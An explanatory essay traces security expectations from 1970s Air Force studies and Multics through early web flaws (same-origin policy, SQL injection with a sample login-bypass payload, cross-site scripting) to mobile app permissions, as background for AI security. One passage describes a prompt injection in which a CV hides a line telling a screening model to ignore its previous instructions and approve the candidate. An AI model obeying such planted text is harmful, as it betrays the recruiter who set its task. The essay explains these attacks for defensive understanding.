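# How security expectations for new computing platforms have developed, from the web to AI systems

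## What is a security expectation, and what was known before the web?

A security expectation is a belief about how well a computing system will resist attack or how well its maker should have protected it. These beliefs have changed repeatedly since the 1960s, when people began sharing computers with strangers. The web, the personal computer, the smartphone and the internet-connected camera all reached the public with serious security weaknesses, and rules about what their makers owed users came later. A similar debate is now under way about AI systems, and both sides cite the earlier cases.

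A few terms recur throughout.

- A platform is a system on which other people build and run applications. Windows is one. So is an AI agent connected to tools, meaning an AI model that acts for a user by operating a browser, say, or an email account.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, describes an IBM machine that would print every user's password for anyone who asked for the password file by name.
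- An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability. On the IBM machine it was a single request to print.
- A vulnerability class is a family of weaknesses with the same cause. One such class is SQL injection, in which text typed into an application runs as a database command.
- A patch is a change to released software that removes a vulnerability, such as an update that stops the IBM machine from printing the password file.
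- A security norm is a shared rule about what makers, operators or researchers ought to do, whether or not a law states it. Many researchers hold, for example, that whoever finds a flaw should tell the maker before telling the public.
- A system is secure by default if it is safe as delivered, without the user or developer having to switch protection on. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, point out that Honeywell shipped the later security features of its Multics operating system to every customer, while other makers supplied theirs only to customers who asked.

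### Prediction and obligation

An expectation can be a prediction, as when a commuter expects the train to be late, or an obligation, as when a manager expects an employee at nine. People constantly mix these meanings when they talk about security, though the two can easily differ. The buyer of a cheap internet-connected camera may feel fairly sure that somebody will break into it and still blame the manufacturer when it happens.

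The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's advice. The panel expected attacks on existing systems to succeed. Every known "tiger team", a group authorised to attack a system as a test, had succeeded, and the panel estimated that breaking into virtually any existing system would cost less than $3,000. It still criticised the designers, complaining that they had considered only benign environments because they thought deliberate attack was unrealistic in the commercial world.

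A designer of the time could have replied that most customers were businesses, and that few of them had asked for protection against a hostile colleague. The designer would be disputing the obligation on the basis of what the product was for, without disputing the prediction.

People make mistakes when they infer one sense of "expectation" from the other. Schell, the Air Force officer who commissioned the panel, describes a major command system whose advocates assured its users that it would keep different levels of classified data apart, since the contract required it. A tiger team then found flaws so deep that the evaluators judged the computer "not only insecure but insecurable". The written requirement was no guide to whether the system would be secure. It is just as unsound to conclude that nobody is to blame for a hack because everybody knows these systems get hacked.

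Obligations can nevertheless change what people can reasonably predict. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* compared cash machine fraud in several countries. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a transaction was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and epidemics of fraud followed, while American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud. Other differences between the banks may have contributed, but spending does not easily explain the result.

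### When data becomes instructions

Many of the attacks in this history work because a system takes data that somebody supplied and carries it out as an instruction.

An office program might print form letters from a clerk's template that reads "Print: Dear [name], your parcel has arrived." The program puts the customer's name into the gap, then carries out every command in the finished text. For Ann Lee, it prints the letter as intended. But if another customer enters "Ann Lee. Print: the address of every customer" in the name field, the program prints the letter and then the address list, because it keeps no record of which words came from the clerk and which from the customer. The customer needs no password or special skill, only a form to fill in. If the program settled what its commands were before inserting the name, it would print the customer's whole entry as a name in the letter.

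In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in material that an AI model reads for a task, and the model follows them. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate might hide a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

The example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. David C traces three older classes of vulnerability (SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows) to the same mishandling of data and instructions. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's script runs in a visitor's browser as if it came from the trusted site. In a buffer overflow, input too long for its allotted space spills into neighbouring memory, where the machine may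 run it. David C thinks the likeness between prompt injection and SQL injection misleads people about how to fix prompt injection.

The confusion is older than any of these names. In the second volume of the 1972 study, Anderson described an operating system with a function for copying small amounts of information between the user's part of memory and the system's own. The function did not check the addresses properly, so a user could copy code over part of the operating system and seize the machine. A second attack, on a different system, got past a check that did work:

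1. The attacker placed an instruction, "jump to my program", in one of the processor's registers, the small slots that hold values in use.
2. The attacker then made an ordinary request, and the operating system, as it always did, saved the contents of the registers in its own protected memory.
3. A second request needed an address to jump to, and the operating system would accept only addresses in protected memory. The attacker gave the address of the saved register.
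4. The check passed. The system ran the planted instruction and handed control to the attacker's program with full privileges.

A defence against part of this problem also existed. The hardware that ran Multics marked which areas of memory held programs and would not run anything stored elsewhere. Karger and Schell wrote in 2002 that many operating systems of the time had only recently begun to use the equivalent feature of PC processors.

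### What the experts had worked out

Early computers ran users' programs one at a time. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, let many people at separate terminals use the same machine at once, so strangers' programs and data were side by side in its memory. In *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) date the distinct concern with computer security to this change. At a public conference in April 1967, Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency told the industry that it must treat users' programs as hostile. Peters thought that a properly designed operating system would probably cost at most 10 percent more than a minimally acceptable one.

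Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, who opened that session, later chaired a Defense Department task force. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, explained why the traditional safeguard of locking the whole machine in a guarded room failed once users sat at distant terminals. The task force concluded that no existing technology could protect classified information on a system open to people without clearance. It also wrote that "it is to be expected that the average commercial software will not provide" the necessary controls, using "expected" purely as a prediction.

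Few civilian engineers could read the report at the time, because the Defense Department kept it confidential until 1975 and RAND reissued it for wider distribution only in 1979. But in a notice on the original printing, the Defense Science Board conceded that the report contained nothing unknown to computer experts or unavailable in a well-stocked technical library.

The Anderson panel went on to attack the usual remedy. Testers would break into a system, its maker would repair what they had found, and the cycle would begin again, a routine that Schell later called the "penetrate and patch treadmill". The panel thought patching known faults futile for the Air Force's purposes. Its best evidence was a large system that the user and the manufacturer had recently repaired after a successful break-in. They had made more than 250 changes, at a cost of 10 to 15 person-years. A second break-in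 then took less than one person-week. The panel's estimates for a single type of system show how little the repairs bought:

| Approach | Cost to the owner | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuild selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rebuild everything | $10 million | attack blocked |

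The first two rows drew on experience with real break-ins. The last was a forecast, since nobody had yet built such a system. The panel's design centred on a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program against a list of what its user may do. It had to resist tampering, check every access without exception, and be small enough for people to analyse completely. Honeywell's GCOS III, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to meet the last requirement.

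Schell's 1979 article explains why the cycle of finding and repairing holes does not end. New testers find new holes even after earlier teams have found all they could. Most holes come from oversights in a difficult design, so the repairs are likely to contain oversights too. The defender must also find every hole, because an attacker needs only one.

Ross Anderson later quantified this imbalance. Suppose a program contains a million bugs, each of which would turn up, on average, once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about one in a hundred. (Anderson gives one in ten, which would take ten times as much testing.) This calculation applies when defenders remove bugs one at a time, but Anderson notes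 that a single fix, such as a better compiler, may remove a whole class of bugs.

Multics was a harder test of the panel's view, because its designers had made security a primary goal from the start, in 1965. Honeywell, the manufacturer, told the Air Force that it was secure enough. Karger and Schell set out to show otherwise, and broke in. One flaw came from a shortcut taken for speed, which let a user change a request after Multics had checked it but before Multics carried it out. They also planted a trap door, a hidden way past the controls, in Honeywell's development system. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon, and nobody found it until about a year after Karger and Schell's 1974 report hinted at it. After Honeywell corrected every flaw they had reported, the two men got in again through a hole that the corrections had opened.

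Schell had a stake in the result because he was promoting the alternative design, but a successful break-in is evidence no matter who performs it. He and his co-author also reported that Multics had significantly better design principles than its contemporaries.

These ideas were in the civilian literature by September 1994, when the web was just reaching a general audience. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994), in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*, describes penetrate and patch as the method of early work in the field, and as a task that in most cases never ended. The people who wrote the first browsers and web servers could have read about these ideas, but may not have.

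### Why commercial platforms went another way

The Air Force abandoned its own programme in 1976, before the redesigned Multics was finished. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. The government then turned from building secure systems to grading commercial ones. Its 1983 criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book, ranked products from D up to A1, and officials assumed that vendors would move up to higher grades.

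By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached class B2 or better. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product that year for lack of a market, and IBM gave away one of its own. The strictest controls existed to stop secrets from leaking to people with lower clearances, and commercial customers neither needed nor used them. Even the military had trouble with these rules, and a message system built on them proved almost unusable in a Naval Research Laboratory trial. Makers of smaller machines concluded that security mattered less on a computer with a single user, but Karger and Schell think the internet proved this wrong.

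Karger and Schell write that vendors would say the market will not pay for high assurance, while customers say that nobody has offered it to them. Both can be true, especially where a vendor gains by reaching the market first.

How well the methods would have worked at scale is also uncertain. In Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013), a specialist rejects Schell's claim that the techniques of the 1980s produced bug-free software, arguing that the software was merely too hard to patch and that its owners kept it safe by controlling everything around it. Lipner adds that when independent researchers began hunting for flaws in the late 1990s, officially evaluated products fared no better than others. But most of those products held the lower grades, so their failures are weak evidence of how the small, analysable core that the Anderson panel wanted would have performed.

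What happened when the public began using platforms built without such a core, and what turned complaints about their flaws into duties for their makers? Does that history give a reason to tolerate prompt injection for now, or to hold AI companies to a stricter standard from the start?

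## What went wrong on the early web, and how did its security rules form?

Tim Berners-Lee developed the web at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, between 1989 and 1991. Few people outside physics noticed it until Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina built Mosaic, an easy-to-use graphical browser, at the University of Illinois in 1992–93, according to *JavaScript* (Wirfs-Brock and Eich, 2020), a history of the language by two people who worked on it. A web server then sent a file and the browser displayed it, so attackers had few ways to abuse the system. Over the next few years, companies and volunteers gradually added features that turned this document system into a platform. People usually found out how to abuse a feature after its release, and agreed on a rule against the abuse later still.

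### Server scripts, cookies and encryption

The Common Gateway Interface (CGI), a 1993 convention, let a web server pass a visitor's input to a program and send back the program's output as a page. This made search pages and order forms possible, but it also made a new kind of attack possible, because anyone on the internet could now send text to a program on the server.

In March 1996 the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for security warnings at Carnegie Mellon University, warned about phf, a sample phone-book script that came with two popular web servers. The script put the visitor's text into an operating system command. It neutralised most of the characters that could start a second command but missed the newline character, so a visitor could add a line and the server would run it. Grossman (2006) recalls in *The origins of Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)* that practitioners called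 their whole subject "CGI security" in those years.

Sample scripts continued to cause security problems. In *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, the hacker rain.forest.puppy (1998) described a demonstration site that Microsoft included with its web server. A button on the site displayed the current page's source code, and a visitor who made a small change to the address could view any file on the same drive. The server's administration pages accepted requests only from the machine itself. But Cold Fusion, another company's web software, came with a sample page that fetched any address a visitor gave it. On a machine running both products, a visitor could reach the administration pages through the sample page, because the request then came from the machine itself.

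Netscape, which Andreessen and Bina helped found, added cookies to its browser in 1994. By default, a web server treats each request as coming from a new visitor, so a shop cannot tell which basket belongs to whom. A cookie is a small piece of text that the server gives the browser to store and return with later requests. Sites soon used cookies for logins as well. After a customer enters the right password, the server sends a cookie containing a long random number and treats anyone who presents that number as the customer. Stealing the cookie therefore gives a thief almost the same access as stealing the password, at least until the customer logs out.

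Netscape also wanted people to feel safe typing in credit card numbers. Its Secure Sockets Layer, or SSL, reached the public in early 1995 and was the web's first widely used encryption. The server presents a certificate that confirms the site's name, issued by a company the browser's maker has approved. The browser and server then agree on a secret key and encrypt everything they exchange. In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, two graduate students at Berkeley, showed that Netscape's browser generated its keys from values an eavesdropper could guess, such as the time of day, and Netscape fixed the flaw. For most of the next two decades, many sites encrypted only their login and payment pages, or nothing.

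SSL protects data travelling between browser and server, but it doesn't affect what happens at either end. On 5 March 1996, a Netscape (1996) press release offered a new web server with "next-generation" SSL. The same day, Ingram (1996), in *JavaScript bugs exposed*, forwarded a newspaper report to a web security mailing list. According to the report, bugs in JavaScript, Netscape's new scripting language, were forcing the company to replace a four-week-old browser.

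### Scripts in the browser and the same-origin policy

Brendan Eich designed JavaScript at Netscape in May 1995. Wirfs-Brock and Eich write that the company was in a hurry, as it had turned down a low offer from Microsoft and expected a direct attack. JavaScript let the author of a page include a small program that ran in the reader's browser, for example to check a form or change a picture when the mouse passed over it.

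Readers were now running programs written by anyone whose page they opened. In December 1995, while the browser was still in public testing, Scott Weston won a $1,000 Netscape prize for a script that collected the address of every page a reader had visited in the current window and sent the list to a server. One address contained a login name and password for an online music shop.

Netscape released the finished version of Navigator 2.0 in early 1996. That March, a notice from the engineers' society IEEE listed three security holes. A script could trick a user into uploading a file by disguising the button, obtain a listing of the user's hard disk, or report every page the user visited during a session. Netscape patched some holes in version 2.01 and added a switch to turn JavaScript off. TidBITS's *Netscape Posts Two Updates* called it ironic that sites relying on JavaScript, including Netscape's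 own, might not load properly with it off.

David Flanagan's *JavaScript: The Definitive Guide* (1997) gives the best account of what followed, under *Security Holes and Security Hobbles*. Netscape would find a way that private information could leak, then "hobble" the language so that scripts could no longer use it. This was penetrate and patch again, and people found new holes almost as soon as version 2.01 was out. After more bad press, Netscape released version 2.02, with notes dated 29 April (Netscape, 1996). This version included a general rule, now known as the same-origin policy.

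Suppose a woman is logged in to her bank in one browser window and has a games site open in another. The bank page shows her balance and account number. A script on the games page tries to read the contents of the bank window. Before the rule, the browser would allow this, and the script could send her details to the owner of the games site. Under the rule, the browser first compares where the two pages came from and blocks the script because they came from different sites. The script can still read other pages from the games site, which a game that uses several windows may need to do.

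*JavaScript Security*, a Netscape manual still available on Oracle's site, defines an origin as the protocol (such as ordinary or encrypted web traffic), the host name and, if the address includes one, the port number. Pages in different folders on one host pass the same-origin check, but pages on different hosts fail it even if one company owns both hosts. A script can use a special exception to widen its page's origin to the company's shared domain name.

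The policy is better dated to the spring of 1996 than to 1995, the year people often give. A later page by Mozilla, Netscape's successor, traces it to Navigator 2.0, but Flanagan's more detailed account, written much closer to the events, includes attacks on 2.0 and 2.01 that the general rule would have stopped.

In *Security of Web Browser Scripting Languages*, Anupam and Mayer (1998), two researchers at Bell Labs, offered a plausible guess about why nobody had designed the rule in. JavaScript could not directly open the user's files or use the network, so its makers probably saw no need to specify what scripts were allowed to do. That reasoning overlooked everything else a browser holds, and in the earliest versions Anupam and Mayer found a "complete absence of access control" between windows. Before scripting, the question had hardly come up, because a page that contains no program cannot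 read another page.

Internet Explorer 3, Microsoft's rival browser, came out after Netscape had adopted the rule and still lacked it. In Netscape's browser the rule existed but had gaps, as Anupam and Mayer demonstrated in 1997:

1. A visitor opens a hostile page. Its script opens a second window, which can be small or hidden behind others, and the script in that window keeps a reference to the original one.
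2. The visitor goes on to other sites in the original window, perhaps a shop.
3. The script in the second window cannot read the shop's page, because the origins differ. But it can send the original window a special kind of address that consists of JavaScript code. Netscape's browser did not apply the origin check to such code, and ran it inside the shop's page.
4. The planted code copies what the visitor types, including passwords and card numbers, and the second window sends the copies to the attacker.

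Encryption did not help because the script read the data before the browser encrypted it or after the browser decrypted it. Netscape issued a patch, but a different attack by another researcher worked on the patched version.

Anupam and Mayer argued that an explicit security design at the start would probably have prevented most of these flaws. They wanted the browser to define what each page's scripts could access, to keep pages apart by default, and to end any trust between two windows as soon as one of them moved to a new page. They already knew which attacks their design had to stop, and they conceded that errors in building it could open new holes. Still, its main ideas came from decades-old operating systems research, and Netscape had arrived at a rough version of one of them after a few months of embarrassing flaws.

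Adding the rule late also caused problems. In *The Data-Tainting Security Model*, another part of the handbook, Flanagan complained that some of Netscape's restrictions broke harmless scripts that had run on earlier versions. The rule also had to allow what sites already did, so a page may still load a script from any other site, and that script runs with all the privileges of the page that loaded it.

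### SQL injection

By the late 1990s many sites kept their records in a database and searched it with SQL, a language of short written commands. When a customer called Ann logs in with the password "tulip", a site might send its database this query:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'ann' AND password = 'tulip'
```

The developer wrote everything except the words ann and tulip, which the program copied from the login form. The query asks for any record in which both the name and the password match. If the database returns a record, the site logs the visitor in as Ann. (A careful site would store a scrambled form of the password, but the attack works in much the same way.)

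An attacker who does not know the password types this into the box for the name, and a single x into the box for the password:

```
ann' --
```

The program copies both entries into their places, and the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'ann' --' AND password = 'x'
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name early. In SQL, two hyphens begin a comment, a note for human readers, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check. The database returns Ann's record, and the site logs the attacker in as Ann. The customer's extra command in the clerk's form letter worked the same way.

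A parameterised query keeps the two kinds of text apart. The developer writes the command with placeholders:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The program sends the visitor's entries as values separate from the command. The database parses the command before it uses either value, so it looks for a customer literally named `ann' --` and finds none.

Histories of SQL injection usually begin with an article by rain.forest.puppy, published on Christmas Day 1998 in the online hacker magazine *Phrack*. The judges of the Pwnie Awards, an annual security prize, credit rain.forest.puppy with discovering the flaw. The article's examples go beyond skipping a password check, because Microsoft's SQL Server would run two commands in a row and a visitor could finish the site's command and add another. The attacker didn't need a database password because the site had already supplied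 its own.

Filtering is harder than it looks. For example, one type of Microsoft web page automatically doubled any quotation mark a visitor typed, so the database would read it as an ordinary character. This protected searches by name, but not searches by telephone number. The database command had no quotation marks around the number, so an attacker could type a number followed by a second command without using a quotation mark.

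The article also contained the remedy. It advised developers to double the quotation marks in text and check that numbers were really numbers, but it recommended above all storing the commands in the database and passing visitors' entries to them as parameters. Developers could do this with the products they already had.

Before publication, one of rain.forest.puppy's colleagues reported the problem to Microsoft. According to the article, the company replied that it was not a problem and that nobody needed to do anything to stop it. We have only the hacker's side, but the answer makes some sense from a database maker's position, because SQL Server was running valid commands as designed. The developer had made the mistake by inserting a stranger's text into a command. That left prevention to thousands of developers, most of whom didn't know they were responsible for it.

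Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, in *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, reported that one Microsoft database engine would run Windows commands embedded in a query, which could give a remote attacker full control of the server. In February 2000 Rain Forest Puppy, in *How I hacked PacketStorm*, described breaking into a well-known security site through the SQL in its forum software. If a security site was running vulnerable code, other sites probably were too. A year later Litchfield, in *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, still found the flaw "all too common" and blamed developers who did not understand it or had never heard of it.

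A vulnerable login page works normally for honest customers, so its developer may never notice the flaw. *SQL Injection Attacks by Example* describes how a tester with no inside knowledge broke into a company's custom-built system through its forgotten-password link. The system ran on a Microsoft server released in 2003, at least four years after the *Phrack* article. The Pwnie judges later noted reports that automated SQL injection had compromised more than half a million websites in a single year.

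### Cross-site scripting

The same-origin policy does not stop an attacker who can get a script into a bank's own page, because the browser treats a script as part of the page that contains it.

Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting*, a list of questions and answers from 2000, explains how an attacker can use a search page to run a script in someone else's browser. When a visitor searches for "banana", the site replies that it could not find the word "banana", so the visitor's text becomes part of the page. If the visitor searches for a short script instead, a careless site will copy that into the page too, and the browser will run it. An attacker can put such a search into a link and persuade somebody else to click it. The script then runs in the victim's browser and can read the site's cookie, which may be enough for the attacker to take over the victim's login.

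In another form of the attack, the site stores the script. Someone posts a message containing it on a discussion board, and it runs for everyone who reads the message. Robertson (2005), in *RE: myspace hack*, remembered this as a known problem on web forums around 1996, before it had a name. Grossman recalls that "cross-site scripting" first described loading another site in a neighbouring frame and reading it, which Netscape's rule was meant to stop. Both recollections date from about ten years later, but they fit the records of 1996.

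Cross-site scripting got its official name in January 2000. Security engineers at Microsoft had been studying the problem since mid-December. Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009) lists the names they were considering on 16 January, including "Synthesized Scripting" and "Fraudulent Scripting". They agreed on "Cross Site Scripting" the next day, and CERT and Microsoft published warnings together on 2 February. Practitioners later shortened the name to XSS because web designers already used CSS for style sheets.

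Microsoft's *Information on Cross-Site Scripting Security Vulnerability* (2000) told customers that cross-site scripting was equally possible on every vendor's products and resulted from common coding practice, not from a defect in any product. It explained that a server cannot reliably strip out scripts because it has no information about what each visitor's browser will treat as one. A browser cannot distinguish an attacker's scripts from the others in a page, since they all arrive from the same server. Only the developer knows, for example, that a search box should accept nothing but letters and numbers.

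This was a good argument against expecting a single patch, but a weaker one about who should do the work. Platform makers could build tools that made safe code easier to write, and eventually they did. By the time of Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025), these tools included libraries that are secure by default and a mechanism that lets a site specify which scripts browsers should accept. Microsoft was still receiving a steady stream of reports about cross-site scripting in its own services.

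In 2000, the CERT Coordination Center recommended that users who wanted the most protection turn off scripting, and warned other users against "promiscuous browsing". It acknowledged that neither measure was a complete solution and that developers would have to fix their pages. Its *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers* gave developers more detailed advice.

Shockro (2000), in *Fwd: CERT Advisory CA-2000-02*, forwarded the warning to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, and asked how such scripts could be more than an annoyance. CERT had received no reports of malicious use. Two days later, Hollebeek (2000), in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, replied that hackers had known about these problems for a long time and that earlier attacks on Hotmail and eBay were of the same kind. CERT's and Hollebeek's accounts differ partly because the attacks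 he cited were not yet called cross-site scripting. By July 2002, Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, was hearing of one or two new cases a day (*When Output Turns Bad*, 2002).

In both of these forms the server puts the attacker's text into the page. In July 2005 the Web Application Security Consortium's *DOM Based Cross Site Scripting or XSS of the Third Kind* (2005) announced an article by Amit Klein about a form in which the page's own script does this in the browser. The script reads part of the page's address, perhaps to greet the visitor by name, and writes it into the page. If the attacker's text comes after a # sign in the address, the browser never sends it to the server, so no filter there can catch it. A reader, Tom (2005), replied that a Microsoft handbook already covered a related attack on files on the user's own computer.

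Websites were vulnerable to this client-side attack long before it was described. In *How the Web Tangled Itself*, Stock, Johns and colleagues tested archived copies of each year's most important sites from 1997 to 2016 and found that some were already vulnerable in 1997.

Three months after Klein's article, Samy Kamkar put a script in a profile on MySpace, then one of the largest social networks. The script copied itself into the profile of each logged-in member who viewed it and reached more than a million profiles within a day. In its questions and answers in 2000, Microsoft had said that a cross-site scripting attack could not spread between visitors to the same site. That was true of attacks that arrive through a link, the kind Microsoft had in mind, but its engineers had not considered sites where visitors write the pages.

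### How the advice became a norm

Until about 2000, people shared information about these flaws through mailing lists, hacker magazines and conference talks. A developer who didn't follow these could honestly claim not to know about the flaws. That excuse became weaker for cross-site scripting after CERT issued a warning about it in 2000. In 2001, Mark Curphey and other volunteers founded the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) to publish free guidance for people who built websites.

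OWASP issued its first Top Ten, a list of the most critical flaws in web applications, in January 2003. Cross-site scripting was fourth, and SQL injection came under "command injection flaws" in sixth place. Practitioners chose the entries by consensus, so the order reflected expert opinion, and they had no power to make anyone follow the list. But a short list with fixed names was easy to use. A customer could ask a supplier whether its site was free of the ten flaws, and the supplier could not easily plead ignorance of them. The payment card industry's security rules later cited OWASP's guidance, which gave it some force over merchants.

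HTTP-only cookies show how slowly a security rule could spread even when it was easy to follow. A developer adds a short flag to a cookie, and the browser still returns the cookie to the server but hides it from scripts. An attacker's script can still act within the page, but it cannot steal the login cookie. Stock and colleagues date support for the flag to 2001 in Internet Explorer and 2006 in Firefox. They found major sites using it only from 2006, and just over 40 percent using it in 2016. The true share was probably higher, since the archive's crawler could not log in and some sites set such cookies only after a login. The lack of support in other browsers is a weak excuse for the delay before 2006, because around nine in ten people used Internet Explorer for much of that time.

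The table gives approximate years for the main flaws. "Common practice" means that most people who needed to apply the fix were doing so, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Flaw | First public description | Fix available | Common practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts reading other sites' pages | 1995–96 | 1996, within months | 1997, about a year later |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 1998, in the same article | after 2005, more than seven years later |
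| Cross-site scripting through the server | about 1996 on forums; 2000 in general | 2000, with the warning | after 2005, more than five years later |
| Theft of login cookies by scripts | 2000 | 2001, a year later | after 2016, more than 15 years later |
| Cross-site scripting in the browser | 2005 | 2005, in the same article | after 2005 |

Fixes came quickly in every case, but they took much longer to be widely adopted. The same-origin policy spread fastest because two companies made nearly all the browsers. Once Microsoft followed Netscape by including it in Internet Explorer 4 in 1997, users were protected automatically, and developers did not have to switch it on. Every other fix in the table depended on individual developers, who had to hear about the flaw, believe that it mattered and change each page that contained it.

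## Did mobile apps start from a stronger position than the web?

Phone apps started from a stronger position than web pages or PC programs, except on the first iPhone, which allowed no outside apps. On a PC of the early 2000s, a program normally ran with all the permissions of the person who started it. If a woman installed a card game, the game could read her letters, copy her saved passwords and send both to its author. The operating system protected people who shared a machine from one another, but it didn't protect her from the game because it treated the game's actions as hers.

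Phone makers added four protections:

- App isolation. Android, Google's phone system, gives each app its own user account, as if every app were a different person sharing the phone. By default, the card game can open only its own files.
- Permissions. An app must ask for anything sensitive outside its own files. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, counted 134 permissions in one version of Android. Some cover harmless actions such as changing the wallpaper, while others cover sending text messages or reading the contact list. Android reserves the most powerful, such as deleting other apps, for software from the phone's maker.
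- Signed apps. A developer signs an app with a secret key, and the phone accepts an update only if the same key signed it. A stranger therefore cannot replace a bank's app with a fake update.
- Store review. Most users get their apps from one store, whose owner can check them first and remove bad ones later.

Isolation and permissions resemble the reference monitor that the Anderson panel proposed in 1972. But the panel wanted a mechanism small enough to analyse completely, whereas Felt and colleagues found permission checks scattered throughout Android's code. Protection therefore depended on Google's programmers putting a check everywhere one was needed.

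### The first iPhone

Apple began selling the iPhone on 29 June 2007. On 17 July, three researchers told the company how to take one over through its web browser. *Security Evaluation of Apple's iPhone* (Miller, Honoroff and Mason, 2007) describes how they fed the browser malformed data until it crashed, then built a web page that exploited the flaw. A phone that opened the page sent its text messages, contacts, call history and voicemail to the researchers' server. A second page made the phone vibrate, and the researchers wrote that the same method could have dialled numbers or recorded sound. An attacker could email a link to such a page, or run a free Wi-Fi hotspot and insert the exploit into any unencrypted page a user visited.

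One flaw in the browser exposed the whole phone because every process that handled network data ran as the administrator. The memory layout was the same on every iPhone, so an exploit that worked on one would work on the others. The phone would also run instructions placed in memory meant for data, which the Multics hardware had prevented decades earlier.

Apple had relied on limiting the ways an attacker could reach the iPhone. The phone ran no outside apps, its browser lacked plug-ins such as Flash, and it refused many types of file. Miller and colleagues thought this was effective as far as it went, but the phone had no further defenses once an attacker got in. They suspected that Apple had put more thought into stopping customers from leaving AT&T, the phone's only US network, than into stopping remote attacks.

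Independent Security Evaluators, the researchers' firm, later reported that Apple had patched the flaws. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in *Security Flaw in the iPhone* (2007) that Apple had to fix the problem but that it was no worse than those on other computers. In *The Proper Benefit of an iPhone Design Mistake*, published that October, he criticised the use of administrator powers for everything, but the design decision that bothered him most was Apple's apparent wish to sell "purchasing appliances rather than networked computers".

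In January 2008 Apple moved most of the main apps out of the administrator's account and into a single shared account. Miller told Cult of Mac that this hardly helped, because an attacker who broke into one app could still reach the others.

Apple opened its App Store that July. It reviewed each app before sale, allowed the phone to run only code with a signature it had authorised, and ran each outside app in its own confined area. Apple had adopted much of what Miller and colleagues had recommended, though it did not start randomising the memory layout until 2011. The first Android phone, which went on sale in autumn 2008, also isolated apps. Apple and Google isolated outside apps from the day they allowed them, whereas Netscape added the same-origin policy to its browser only after people had abused scripts.

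### What apps did with their permissions

Isolation stopped one app from opening another's files, but it did not control what an app did with data the user had agreed to share. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) modified Android to track how apps used such data. It labelled sensitive data, such as a location reading, and kept the label attached when an app copied the data, saved it or passed it to another app. If labelled data left the phone over the network, TaintDroid recorded which app had sent it and where it went.

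The researchers surveyed 1,100 popular free apps and found 358 that asked for internet access along with the location, camera or microphone. They tried out 30 of these, chosen at random, for just over 100 minutes in total. The system flagged 105 transmissions, of which 37 were clearly legitimate, such as requests for a map of the user's surroundings. The other 68 came from 20 of the 30 apps. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising companies' servers without asking, and seven sent the phone's unique identification number to their own servers. One app sent the phone number and SIM card details as soon as it was installed, before its first use, and again every time the phone started.

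These apps do not represent all Android apps, since the researchers chose from those with access to sensitive data. They also classified the transmissions by hand and called them "potential" misuse. But the journal version of *TaintDroid* reports that a repeat of the study in 2012 found a similar fraction of apps misusing data. No app had to defeat Android's protections to do this. Under Android's rules, a user who let a weather app use her location and the internet had also let it send her location to advertisers.

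Apple's app review had a similar gap. In February 2012 a developer noticed that Path, a social network app in Apple's store, was copying users' whole address books to its servers. Apple's rules forbade taking such data without permission, but the iPhone's software did not enforce them. Later that year Apple changed the software so that apps had to get the user's permission before reading contacts.

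Android's permissions worked only if developers asked for no more than they needed and users refused unreasonable requests. Felt and colleagues tested the first condition with a tool that compared the permissions an app requested with those its code could use. About a third of 940 apps asked for too many. Most of these asked for only one extra, and 6 percent of them asked for more than four, which looks more like developers' confusion than a deliberate attempt to get more access.

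Google's documentation gave developers little help. It listed permission requirements for 78 functions, while the researchers' tests found 1,259 functions that needed a permission, as well as six errors in the documentation. Developers filled the gaps with guesses and advice from message boards, some of it wrong. One common mistake was requesting access to the camera when the app didn't need it. An app needs no permission to have the phone's own camera app take a picture for it, and 81 percent of the apps that requested camera access unnecessarily took pictures this way.

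Few users noticed or understood the permissions that early Android apps requested. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports on an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study in which researchers interviewed another 25 and watched them install apps. At the time of the study, Android showed the list of permissions once, at installation, and users had to accept them all or give up the app. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42 percent did not know that permissions existed. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

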